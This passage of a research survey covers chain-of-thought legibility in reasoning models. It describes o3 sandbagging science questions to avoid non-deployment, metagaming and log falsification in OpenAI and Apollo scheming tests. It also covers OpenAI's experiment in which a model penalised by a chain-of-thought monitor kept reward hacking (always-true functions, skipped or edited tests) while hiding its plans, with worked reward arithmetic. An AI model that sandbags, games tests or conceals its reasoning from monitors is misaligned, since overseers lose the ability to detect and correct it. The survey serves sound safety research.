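Jose then tested whether the unreadable text helped QwQ answer correctly. He cut QwQ's reasoning at the first chunk that scored 6 or more, gave the model only the text before that chunk, and made it answer immediately. Jose reports a 53% fall in accuracy, while in his forum summary he reports a 36% increase in incorrect answers. He got similar results when he used 500-character chunks so that less of the readable text was removed along with the unreadable text. He didn't let QwQ resume reasoning after the cut because it usually wrote at least as much again.

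Harder questions produced less legible reasoning, which worried Jose because hard problems are where a monitor would most need to read the reasoning. But when he sampled 100 answers from QwQ for each question and compared answers to the same question, legibility barely correlated with correctness. The correlation averaged 0.061 and was positive for some questions and negative for others.

### How the findings fit together

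Illegibility can rise with difficulty across questions and still be uncorrelated with correctness among attempts at the same question. Suppose a model answers an easy question 100 times and gets 90 right, and 10 of the 100 chains are illegible. It answers a hard question 100 times and gets 30 right, and 60 of the chains are illegible. If legibility makes no difference to success on either question, 9 of the 10 illegible chains on the easy question and 18 of the 60 on the hard one will be right. Pooling the two questions gives 27 right out of 70 illegible chains, or 39%, against 93 out of 130 legible ones, or 72%. The illegible chains are right less often in the pooled data only because most of them come from the hard question.

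The 53% fall is also compatible with the lack of correlation between legibility and accuracy, because truncation removes everything after the first illegible chunk, including any sensible later steps and often the conclusion. Readers made this objection under Jose's forum post. One of them predicted, with 90% confidence, that deleting only the nonsense and retraining the model on the cleaned text would reduce performance by at most 3%.

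Jose agreed that some sensible words survive among the nonsense but doubted that anyone could pick them out reliably. When he asked a Claude model to explain one passage, it replied only that it was confused. He expected a loss of more than 3% for text as garbled as that of OpenAI's o3, which has its own peculiar vocabulary. He had planned to run the retraining experiment but never did.

The truncation test shows that QwQ needed something in the later part of its reasoning, but not that it needed the gibberish. If the gibberish were a superior private code, chains written in it should succeed more often, so the lack of correlation between gibberish and success counts against that idea, as Jose himself concluded. He also noted that the Claude models performed very well with readable reasoning, though they may have had less reinforcement learning of this kind.

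### Faulty hosting and an unreliable grader

R1 is too large for most researchers to run themselves, so they pay a hosting company to run it. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* argues that the company Jose used, Targon, had set the model up badly. Its author had often seen badly configured copies of R1 lapse into "token soup", strings of words and fragments that look almost random.

He reran Jose's code on the same 100 questions, three times each, changing only the host. Both companies appear to have served R1 with its numbers rounded to 8 bits, so rounding doesn't explain the difference.

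| R1 on 100 GPQA questions, three attempts each | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |
| Incorrect answers, on the questions with the worst gibberish in Jose's data | 78% | 48% |

No chain from Novita scored above 5. The accuracy figures matter most because they make it hard to argue that Targon was running the proper R1 and Novita a blander one. The clean final answers in Jose's data fit less well with a bad setup, which the note says can garble answers as well as reasoning. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so neither host can be compared with an official copy.

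Jose conceded most of this in his reply, calling the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepting that his paper had made some claims without good evidence. He had relied on the hosting marketplace's labels when he should have tested which company's copy performed best. He still thought the truncation and correlation results were interesting, and believed, without much confidence, that QwQ depended less on the host. But he argued that lower accuracy doesn't prove illegible reasoning was useless, because it could be worse than readable reasoning and still be better than none.

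In April 2026, *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reported a second attempt, again using Novita for R1. R1 again did not produce the gibberish. Regrading Jose's original text gave much the same scores, which ruled out a change in the grader as the cause. QwQ's high scores did reappear, but other grader models given the same text and instructions produced scores substantially different from GPT-4o's.

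Some of the text that GPT-4o had marked as illegible was readable. Chains with 100 or more Chinese characters were much more likely to get a high illegibility score, but when another model translated a sample of the foreign passages, it judged almost all of them coherent in context. GPT-4o also tended to give higher scores to chains full of "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". Frequent changes of direction make a chain tiresome to read, but a monitor can still follow it. Some of QwQ's apparent gibberish was therefore the bilingual reasoning that Li and colleagues had studied, and some was ordinary hesitation.

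In a comment on Jose's post, the same researcher described a test of QwQ that avoids truncation. The test gives QwQ a complete chain of thought, has it answer several times, and compares the accuracy of those answers with its usual accuracy on that question. Chains with worse legibility scores led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length, because longer chains tended to be both more helpful and less legible.

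### Producing gibberish on purpose

Hosting can't explain strange text that appears when researchers train a model themselves. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, published in January 2026, tried to produce such text. The project applied further reinforcement learning on maths problems to two small models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1.

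Sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens during training, had the strongest effect. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for varied output, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote more and more strange tokens while its accuracy on school arithmetic held steady or improved. At 1.3, or without the bonus, few or no strange tokens appeared. On a larger set of problems, the high temperature produced them even without the bonus, and the model then wrote some nonsense even at an ordinary temperature of 1.

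In one problem, Carrie wants an $800 phone, can trade in her old one for $240, and earns $80 a week. The model's reasoning mixes scraps of computer code, emoji, and Thai and Korean characters with plain English steps showing that 800 − 240 = 560 and 560 / 80 = 7 weeks. The researchers found the same mix in almost every example, with the steps that led to the answer still readable. The model seemed to have learned to ignore the rest. Some of the same tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", turned up in separate runs. The model couldn't explain what its strange tokens meant, and the working was already in English, both of which count against the idea that the tokens were a shared code.

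The project also reversed the KL penalty, so that the model earned reward for moving away from its original word probabilities. The small models usually did this in the easiest way, by solving the problem normally and then filling the end of the response with hundreds of repeated punctuation marks. At a low temperature of 0.3, the reasoning often stayed completely normal despite the reward.

The experiments used small models on mostly easy problems, and the researchers judged whether the nonsense was useful by reading the transcripts, not by deleting it and retraining. One commenter on the project expects that models would eventually find some use for the nonsense because it is already there, and using it occasionally should earn slightly more reward than never using it. If so, longer training could make models rely on text that was once useless, even if nobody rewarded illegibility. The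 runs so far are too short to rule this out.

### Pressure on length

Neither R1-Zero's reward nor R1's included a length penalty, so such a penalty can't have caused their language mixing. The only limit on length was the maximum response size, which was 32,768 tokens for R1 and 65,536 for R1-Zero late in training.

In the January 2026 project, researchers tried to produce a working shorthand by asking the 7-billion-parameter model for a set number of tokens and rewarding it for coming close. In a short run with a budget of 10 tokens, the model cut its responses to about 270 tokens and got 86.5% of answers right, compared with 88.8% on a budget of 500. After a longer run with a budget of 50, it used almost exactly 50 tokens but stopped doing the maths. Asked how far ahead A finishes in a 200-metre race if A takes 18 seconds and wins by 7 seconds, it stated twice that the result was 14 metres.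 The correct answer is 56 metres, because B takes 25 seconds and so runs at 8 metres a second. In another run the budget shrank gradually, and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47% while the reasoning stayed generally legible. The researchers found no good example of compressed reasoning that was both unreadable and functional.

A minimum length may do more damage to the prose. A commenter on the project had been training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast events and noticed its reasoning getting shorter. He then penalised it for going outside a range of 800 to 1,200 tokens, and it started to write rambling, half-coherent paragraphs about market timing. A range of 200 to 1,000 gave normal text, and one centred on 1,600 gave complete gibberish. He had deleted the logs, so the evidence is anecdotal, but one would expect padding from a model that has to keep writing after it has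 finished any useful reasoning.

Brevity can also make reasoning in good English harder for a weaker model to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave weaker models incomplete reasoning from stronger ones and measured how well they finished the task. Across 85,000 chains of thought from 12 models, the reasoning of the highest-performing and the most efficient models was the least helpful. The comparison doesn't show that training for brevity caused this, but a weaker monitor may be unable to follow a terse step that gives a strong model no trouble.

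### Text that survives because it once accompanied reward

Under the vestigial-reasoning hypothesis, which the loan-application model illustrated earlier, junk text that doesn't help produce the answer would be left over from successful attempts in training. The high-temperature runs closely resemble this. Random tokens appeared often during training, the model still reached correct answers, and the tokens kept appearing at normal temperatures.

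Jose favoured a modified version for the open models. He thought the strange tokens might still trigger useful internal computation, since each one gives the network another pass, even if the tokens themselves don't express that computation. He drew on other researchers' finding that reinforcement learning can work even better when it updates only the 20% of tokens the model is least certain about. If a few tokens mostly determine how the reasoning proceeds, training may neglect the tokens between them.

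Caleb Biddulph, who had proposed the hypothesis, objected in the discussion of Jose's post that "vestigial" ought to mean useless. In the loan experiment he had used to illustrate his idea, the trained model made the rewarded decision 99.5% of the time with its written reasoning and 81.3% of the time when it had to answer immediately. He thinks performance fell because removing even useless text put the model in an unfamiliar situation. To test this explanation, he suggested deleting the illegible tokens or replacing them with dots, then retraining the model on the result. If performance recovers, the tokens carried no information. Until someone runs that test on QwQ, the 53% fall is consistent with both Jose's explanation and Biddulph's.

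Useless reasoning doesn't have to look strange. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models on 40 puzzle-like tasks and measured how far the answer depended on the reasoning. They stopped the chain of thought after each token in turn and recorded the probability that the model then gave to its eventual answer:

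causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability after the first k tokens, p_T is the probability after all of them, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when p_k and p_T are equal. A model whose answer is fixed before it starts writing scores close to zero. A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether another model can get the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together.

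For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, outcome-based training lowered causal importance on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the tasks that ended with low scores for both, Yu and colleagues found that a model trained to answer without written reasoning did about as well. The reward had improved the answers on these tasks, but the written reasoning contributed little to them. On the remaining tasks, final accuracy was 18 points higher when the model was trained with reasoning than without it, so the reasoning probably contributed to the answers there.

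For eight of the tasks with nearly useless reasoning, the team trained the model to imitate worked explanations from a stronger model before reinforcement learning, much as DeepSeek had done with R1's cold-start data. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without any. Final accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples. DeepSeek had skipped imitation for fear of limiting R1-Zero, but it improved both reasoning and accuracy in these small models.

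Adding either measure to the reward also improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy. Yu and colleagues worried that a model rewarded for sufficiency would copy the question into its reasoning, so they checked with a stricter version of the measure that removed paraphrases of the question. The scores still rose, which resolved most of the concern. Jose is warier of rewarding the text directly. He warns that many ways of training for readable reasoning could teach a model to write what looks good to the grader without changing its actual computation.

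## OpenAI's o3 and its unusual vocabulary

OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025 and showed users only summaries of its chain of thought. Outsiders got their first good look at the raw text that September, when OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment*. OpenAI wrote in its summary of the project, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), that Apollo had limited access to the private reasoning of o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. Some of that reasoning was in very unusual English.

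The project was about scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. The odd vocabulary was a side finding, but it was awkward because the researchers were reading the reasoning to learn why a model had lied or withheld information. They tested deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before acting. It cut o3's rate of such covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautions that the results depend on being able to read and trust the reasoning.

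### Words far more common than on the web

Bronson Schoen of Apollo, the lead author, and his colleagues looked for odd words by comparing frequencies:

over-representation = word's share of the chain of thought / word's share of general web text

The extreme cases included "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage", according to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*. "Overshadow" had the highest ratio, appearing up to 60,000 times as often as in web text. At that ratio, a word that normally appears once in ten million words would appear about once in every 170.

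o3 used the odd words more often on the GPQA science questions than in the tests for scheming. This counts against the idea that it used them to disguise misbehaviour, since a model has little to hide when answering a science question.

A high ratio can also come from one repeated phrase. A reader who searched the published transcripts of one test found "marinade" 114 times, 100 of them in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade".

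Some of the words had fairly stable meanings. The Decoder reports that "watchers" often meant human overseers, while "fudge" and "cunning" were associated with breaking rules. A monitor could learn these like any jargon. "Illusions" and "overshadow" were harder to interpret because their meanings shifted. In one transcript, o3 wrote that a developer's instruction "overshadows" the user's, where most people would write "overrides". Elsewhere it used the word as a noun, in "They may test overshadow". The sentence "we can elegantly pick overshadow to appear not incompetent" reads better without the word. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, Schoen said that the vocabulary's meanings depended on context and never became fixed.

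### What a reader can get from one passage

One of the more readable examples comes from a test in which o3 learns that scoring above 50% on a set of science questions will stop its developers from deploying it. Deliberately scoring low in such a case is called sandbagging. The model considers whether the test is looking for models clever enough to do this, and notices a problem: a low score could equally come from a model that doesn't know any physics. It then writes:

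> But overshadow parted illusions: The typical model (ChatGPT) is high performance

The rest of the argument is easy enough to follow. ChatGPT would normally do well, so a low score would look like cunning rather than ignorance, and the model decides to answer badly. Judging by its position, "overshadow parted illusions" may mean something like "but here's the catch", though the argument makes sense without it.

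The passage also doesn't establish why the model sandbagged. In the comments under the LessWrong copy of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), Schoen said that experiments altering the reasoning had not made clear whether this argument caused the decision. He compared reducing such a trace to a single story with reading tea leaves. Even in ordinary English, the reasoning would be compatible with several explanations that can't all be true, because it goes back and forth so much.

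Other passages have no argument to follow. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, read one aloud that included "we can glean synergy customizing illusions" and "lighten disclaim overshadow intangible". He then asked the interviewer whether the model had schemed.

### Before and after safety training

The 2025 study mostly described the released version of o3, which had been through several kinds of training. In the metagaming report, which OpenAI published in March 2026, Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed earlier versions of o3 through part of its capabilities training, the reinforcement learning meant to make it better at tasks, before any safety training.

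Metagaming is their term for reasoning about how someone might score or monitor the model, when that lies outside the test's scenario. It became more common during this training. In alignment tests, the share of responses in which o3 said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant.

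o3's words for oversight, such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", were rare early in the run but became more common later. A growing share of the uses referred to something outside the story, such as whoever or whatever was grading the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these terms only after extensive reading by hand, because a word like "scoreboard" looks normal in a passage about a game and doesn't stand out in a frequency count as "disclaim" and "illusions" do.

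The word "Redwood" shows how this vocabulary can mislead a careful reader. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred it was being evaluated but named the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the name may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or testing. In their own five tests, o3 wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

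They also compared a late checkpoint from capabilities training with the released o3:

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Sandbagging on science questions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

In the bottom row's test, the model has a strong instruction to keep a treatment plant running and must decide whether to record readings that break a limit. The result looks like a success for safety training, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to act honestly for honest reasons or learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. The figures measure what o3 reasoned about, not how clearly it wrote, so they can't show where the strange prose came from.

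Schoen said in forum discussions that he thinks outcome-based training gave words new meanings, and that the safety training afterwards produced most of the repeated strings, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". He had originally attributed both to capabilities training, but changed his mind after reading output from earlier checkpoints and not seeing the extreme repetition there.

The evidence for the first half is fairly good. The new uses of "watchers" and "aggregator" increased before o3 had any safety training, so safety training can't have caused that increase. It is less clear how new these uses are, since "watcher" already means someone who watches and "scoreboard" is an easy metaphor for a scoring system. A model that reasons more about oversight also uses more words for it, so part of the increase may reflect a change of subject. The use of "Redwood" to mean safety testing in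 general is a clearer case of semantic drift.

There is less evidence that safety training caused the repetition. It could plausibly affect the prose, because deliberative alignment includes a stage in which the model imitates example reasoning, which changes the chain of thought directly. But the metagaming report doesn't claim that this stage caused the repetition, and it gives no count of repeated strings before and after. The checkpoint came from only part of o3's capabilities training, so other changes before release could have contributed. Schoen acknowledged that the comparison doesn't prove that imitation has to damage legibility.

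o3 was already using the odd words before safety training. "Overshadow parted illusions" comes from the checkpoint before that training, and Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that the vocabulary increased sharply during capabilities training. So safety training at most made o3 repeat words it had already picked up. If Schoen is right, this made the model's reasoning harder to read. OpenAI could test Schoen's explanation by safety-training copies of the same checkpoint with and without the example reasoning, then counting the repetitions in each.

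### Typing the odd words back to o3

Outsiders can't edit o3's private reasoning, so one forum user put the odd words in a request instead. He asked for a new kind of sudoku and inserted strings such as "marinade disclaim illusions" between the instructions. In its visible reasoning, o3 worked on the puzzle without mentioning them. When he replaced them with "glitch quantum glitch syntax" and similar words, o3 commented on the phrase. The user tentatively suggested that the odd words were padding, which pushes the network's internal state in some simple direction without meaning anything.

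The comparison has several problems. Models see a great deal of junk text in training, including badly copied web pages, and usually do best to ignore it. "Glitch" could also pass for a theme for a puzzle, while "disclaim" could not. Another user repeated the second prompt and got only a brief remark about a "glitchy feel". He then tried near-synonyms of the odd words, including "renounce sauce renounce visions", and o3 took this as a possible request to leave out references. Both users were reading summaries, so o3 may have commented on the odd words in reasoning they never saw. (The first user had also misspelled the first "disclaim", so o3 didn't receive quite the string he had intended.)

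Even a clear result would have proved little, because OpenAI's format separates the user's message from the model's chain of thought, and a model can treat the same word differently in each. Similarly, a person who writes "x" in private notes to mean "check this later" doesn't give it that meaning when reading someone else's letter.

The user who ran the test later found evidence against his own theory when he counted uses of "marinade". He thought that 100 identical phrases didn't look like pure padding. Schoen also suspected that the words sometimes carried meaning, since "disclaim illusions of" often made rough sense in context. He guessed that the words may have started as an accident of training, become useful in some contexts, and remained meaningless in others.

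A proper test would be to delete the odd words from o3's chain of thought, let it continue from there, and see whether its answers change. Schoen has said he would like to see that experiment. Users can't run it, and OpenAI has also disabled the setting for making particular words less likely in its reasoning models.

### GPT-5 and the Codex models

Some of o3's unusual vocabulary also appears in the reasoning of later OpenAI models. METR published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later model for programming, and both contain words such as "marinade" and "illusions". GPT-5 also wrote stray pairs of quotation marks where a noun seemed to be missing.

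Later examples are scarce and less consistent. Two chains of thought from GPT-5.2, printed in a paper on controllability, contain none of o3's odd words, but two examples are too few to judge the whole model. Schoen and his colleagues also looked for the vocabulary in gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download, and didn't find it. Schoen guesses that OpenAI filtered it out. This is unfortunate because, if the vocabulary had been there, researchers could have run the deletion test on an open model.

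OpenAI's February 2026 system card for *GPT-5.3-Codex*, a newer programming model, describes Apollo's tests of a near-final version. Apollo found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. Apollo reported that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes in otherwise English sentences, and that they were more frequent when the reasoning had deteriorated into loops.

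This is closer to QwQ's language mixing, which bilingual readers could follow, than to o3's private meanings for English words. The measure misses French and Spanish, which use the Latin script, and English words used with odd meanings. The 34-fold increase therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5.3-Codex still used "overshadow", or whether its reasoning as a whole was harder to read than GPT-5's.

Developers often train a new model on text from an older one before starting reinforcement learning, and some forum commenters suspect that OpenAI did this with o3's reasoning. If so, GPT-5 could have learned "marinade" by imitation. The word's appearance in three models would then be evidence of one unusual training run whose vocabulary later models copied, rather than of three separate drifts.

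### Default or accident

Schoen thinks outcome-based training produces semantic drift by default, much as people's private notes drift when nobody else has to read them. He points to the o3 checkpoints, DeepSeek's complaints about R1-Zero's readability, and Meta's report on its programming model, Code World Model. According to Meta, gibberish usually lowers the reward and declines early in reinforcement learning, but it can increase later if some attempts containing it succeed.

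On this view, a readable chain of thought is a reason to ask what the developer did to it. Schoen suspects that the newer GPT-5 models write more conventional reasoning because OpenAI applied training pressure to the text. He says the same of Anthropic's models, and some of their training did act on the reasoning. He compared o3's reasoning before safety training to the notes on his phone, which he writes in a shorthand that has changed over time and that others probably couldn't read. He isn't predicting an alien language, and he expects that easy remedies exist.

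Nostalgebraist, the pseudonymous researcher who wrote *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, considers o3 an outlier. He has read reasoning from many other model families, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, and found nothing as strange. Some of those models are more capable than o3, and some probably had more reinforcement learning. On GPQA, he found that R1's reasoning was usually fluent to the end, while o3's started out odd but readable and soon turned into strings like "vantage parted illusions".

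Nostalgebraist attributes this to a poorly constrained training process. He thinks models at the current level of ability can reach good answers with reasoning that varies widely in legibility, and that the style a model ends up with depends on the starting model and the details of the set-up. He noted that o3 once repeated the same 14-word phrase 14 times, which would be a very inefficient way to compute anything. When Schoen attributed the repetition to safety training, Nostalgebraist replied that o3's reasoning before that stage was already less legible than that of any other model he knew.

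Nostalgebraist and Schoen agree on more than their exchange suggests. Nostalgebraist doesn't claim that models naturally settle into polished English, and he accepts that o3's reasoning may have been under less pressure than its rivals'. Schoen agrees that the released o3's reasoning is particularly hard to read. They disagree about what to infer from the other models whose reasoning is readable.

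Nostalgebraist objected that no observation of a finished model seemed able to count against Schoen's view. An unreadable chain of thought supported it, and a readable one could always be the result of undisclosed training pressure. Schoen answered that a model with an unknown training history shouldn't count as evidence for either side. That is reasonable, but it excludes most of the models anyone has examined. The objection also applies to Nostalgebraist's own view, since anyone can blame an unreadable chain of thought on a bad training set-up after the fact.

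After the rerun of Jose's experiment, R1 no longer provides much independent support for Schoen's claims, although Jose wrote in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* that he thought they held up without it. There is still good evidence that the use of ordinary words changed during one run of outcome-based training. That evidence doesn't establish how often this happens, and it gives little reason to expect language as strange as o3's elsewhere. Even mild drift could be a problem for monitoring, though, because a search for unusual words would miss "scoreboard" and "Redwood".

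### What would separate the two views

Training records would be the most useful evidence. For each model, a developer would need to disclose whether any reward, filter or set of examples had affected the wording of the reasoning, including examples inherited from earlier models. If several heavily trained models had received no such pressure and still used words in their normal senses, that would be strong evidence against Schoen's view. If they had each developed odd terms like o3's "watchers", the drift could hardly be an accident specific to OpenAI.

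Companies may not publish this, but researchers could run the experiment themselves. They could train ten copies of one base model on the same tasks with the same outcome reward, without rewarding or penalizing the reasoning itself, and vary only the random seed and the examples each copy starts from. Schoen's view implies that most of the ten would drift, while nostalgebraist's implies that drift would depend heavily on how each copy starts. The researchers would have to check what words refer to at successive checkpoints, as OpenAI did, because counting rare words or scoring general readability could miss a change in meaning.

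*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* is the closest study so far. Sampling temperature had a strong effect in that project, which fits Nostalgebraist's emphasis on the set-up. But its models started by imitating R1's mostly readable reasoning. The project also used another model to rate readability from 0 to 100 and didn't track what particular words meant, so it could easily have missed the kind of drift Schoen describes.

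Schoen has proposed training a model to translate drifted reasoning back into ordinary English, another experiment that would be useful whichever of them is right. Researchers would need to check the translations against what the original model went on to do, because a fluent translator could easily turn "overshadow parted illusions" into a sensible statement that doesn't reflect o3's reasoning.

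## OpenAI's 2025 experiment in penalising flagged reasoning

As far as outsiders can tell, nobody rewarded o3 for its odd vocabulary. In March 2025, a month before o3's release, OpenAI published an experiment in which researchers deliberately put pressure on a model's chain of thought by lowering the model's reward whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. The model still learned to cheat, though less often than it did without the penalty, and its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating. Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues reported the experiment in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, and OpenAI summarised it in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025).

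### Passing the tests without doing the work

The model was in the same class as o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI's early reasoning models. For each task it received a partly finished code repository and had to make all the unit tests pass. A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the result. The model alternated between reasoning and actions such as opening or editing a file.

During training, the model found two reward hacks that worked in nearly all of its environments. One ended the program early and reported success, and the other made the testing software skip the tests. Use of each hack rose sharply until the researchers noticed it and fixed the bug that allowed it.

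Other cheats were specific to particular tasks. The Decoder describes one in which the model noticed that the tests checked only for successful completion, so it wrote a function that always returned "true". In another, it built an empty imitation of pandas, a data-analysis library, and kept replacing project files with dummies until the tests passed. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by the blogger thezvi, includes an example in which the model recovered a solution from compiled files that someone had accidentally left in the project.

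### What the monitor caught

OpenAI used a simple prompt to make GPT-4o a monitor. One version was given only the monitored model's actions (edits and commands). The other was also given the chain of thought and was far more effective, because the model often wrote down its plan before carrying it out, sometimes beginning with "Let's hack".

Recall is the share of actual hacks that a monitor flags. The figures usually quoted for the paper are about 95% for the monitor that read the reasoning and about 60% for the monitor that saw only actions. OpenAI's summary gives no percentages, but its chart shows the same pattern, with the first monitor catching nearly all the hacks the second caught and many more. This high recall depends on the model writing out its plans, so it can't be assumed for a model trained to write differently.

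OpenAI expects the gap between the two monitors to widen as models take on larger tasks. A reviewer might never find a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code, but could easily spot a sentence in the model's reasoning that mentions it.

### Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward

Because the monitor was so good at detecting cheating, an obvious next step was to train the model against it. Baker and his colleagues lowered the model's reward when the monitor flagged its reasoning, and compared it with a baseline model trained without this penalty. For this experiment they let the monitor read only the chain of thought, so that they could study the effect of penalising the reasoning alone.

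OpenAI sorted the results into honest solutions, cheating that the monitor caught and cheating that it missed. Its summary plots all three as curves over training but doesn't state the rates. The penalised model solved more tasks honestly than the baseline and cheated less, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained.

Early in training, the penalised model was more capable and hacked no more than the baseline, which the researchers call "a strict improvement" in a passage that thezvi quotes from the paper. Further into training, the model began to write harmless-looking reasoning and then carry out hacks that the reasoning hadn't discussed.

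thezvi describes a toy task in the paper, a "honeypot" with one simple hack that was easy to detect, so researchers could count even the cheating that the monitor missed. The baseline model cheated more and more. The penalised model cheated less but still at a fairly high rate, and the monitor didn't flag those hacks. In both runs, honest success eventually declined. The paper points out that real tasks may have no independent count of cheating, in which case nobody could tell that the penalised model was misbehaving.

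The researchers also tried using the monitor only after training, to discard flagged answers from a set of attempts, with mixed results.

OpenAI shows one transcript from each model. The baseline model writes that it can skip every test, offers the excuse that a component hasn't been implemented, and then skips them. The penalised model investigates why a counter called "succession" has the wrong value. It begins with "Nothing problematic here", considers several places where the counter might go up by mistake, and settles on one. Then it edits the test so that it no longer checks the counter.

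Anyone who saw that edit would recognise the cheat. OpenAI says that hacking in this way was possible only because the monitor couldn't see the model's actions, so a monitor with full access might have caught it. The experiment still shows that the reasoning lost most of its value as a warning, which matters most when the actions are too long or complicated to check.

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment modelled on the honeypot. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model short programming problems with two visible tests and one hidden test. The reward depended only on the visible tests, so the model could earn it with code that handled only those two cases. A copy of the same Qwen model served as the monitor.

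When the reward included the monitor's verdict, hacking fell for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then returned in a form the monitor no longer detected. The researchers had first trained the model on a few examples of cheating so that it would try both cheating and solving tasks legitimately, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often the problem arises unprompted. It does reproduce the same order of events in a much smaller model.

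### Why the unmentioned cheat wins

The order of events follows from the reward. Suppose, using illustrative numbers rather than OpenAI's, that a rewarded attempt earns one point, honest work succeeds 10% of the time, and 98% of cheats pass the tests. Once the penalty is in place, a cheat with a written plan earns the point only 5% of the time, because the monitor usually finds the plan.

| Average reward per attempt | No penalty | Penalty on flagged reasoning | Penalty, plus tests that reject 95% of cheats |
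|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cheat with the plan written down | 0.98 | 0.05 | under 0.01 |
| Cheat with no mention of the plan | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

Without the penalty, the reward strongly favours cheating, whether or not the model writes about it in its chain of thought. The model therefore has no incentive to hide its cheating, which is consistent with how openly the baseline model writes about it.

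Suppose the penalty is now added, and the model has so far written out its plan every time it cheated. Of 100 attempts, 70 are honest and 30 are cheats. The average reward is 0.085. Honest attempts score 0.015 above this average and cheats score 0.035 below it, so training shifts the model toward honest work, which produces the early gain.

Sooner or later, an attempt happens to cheat without stating its plan. If one attempt in 100 does this and 29 still announce their cheating, the average score rises only to about 0.094. The silent cheat beats that average by 0.89 and honest work beats it by 0.006, so training reinforces each silent cheat about 150 times as strongly as each honest attempt. Once 10 attempts in 100 cheat silently, 10 cheat openly and 80 are honest, the average is 0.183. Honest work now scores below average, so training discourages it. The honeypot runs also showed honest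 success declining late in training.

Better tests change which strategy earns the most reward because they lower the value of a cheat however the model words its reasoning. In the last column, where only 5% of cheats pass, honest work earns twice the reward of the best alternative. Honest work earns the most when it succeeds more often than a silent cheat. If it succeeds 10% of the time, the tests must reject more than 90% of cheats. A suite that rejects 80% leaves a silent cheat worth 0.20, double the reward for honest work. The same suite would be good enough for a model that can honestly solve half its tasks.

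Letting the monitor read actions helps in the same way, but it has to be very good at catching silent cheats. If it caught 60% of them and cancelled the reward for those, the average reward for a silent cheat would still be 0.39.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) made this kind of comparison in actual training runs. They trained a small Qwen model on coding problems with a loophole in the tests. The model wrote no chain of thought, so the results concern monitors that judge the finished code or the network's internal activity. The model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. One monitor was artificial and worked by taking the correct verdict and flipping it at random 10% of the time.

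Against that monitor, they put the expected reward at 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Both figures follow if the penalty is 3 points and honest attempts succeed 35% of the time:

hacking: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The last term in the second line accounts for false alarms. Honest work still earned more reward than hacking, and the artificial monitor did suppress hacking. Realistic monitors that were equally accurate in tests before training did worse, because their mistakes were not random but followed patterns that the model could learn to exploit. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to the 5% in the table above, which holds only if the monitor stays as accurate as it was at the start.

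Wong and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the problems. With no monitor, every run on the hard set ended in reward hacking. The share of runs that did so fell to 60% on an easier set, where the untrained model solved 49% of problems instead of 20%. Raising the honest success rate evidently helps, but here it was far from enough to prevent reward hacking.

### Omission or a code?

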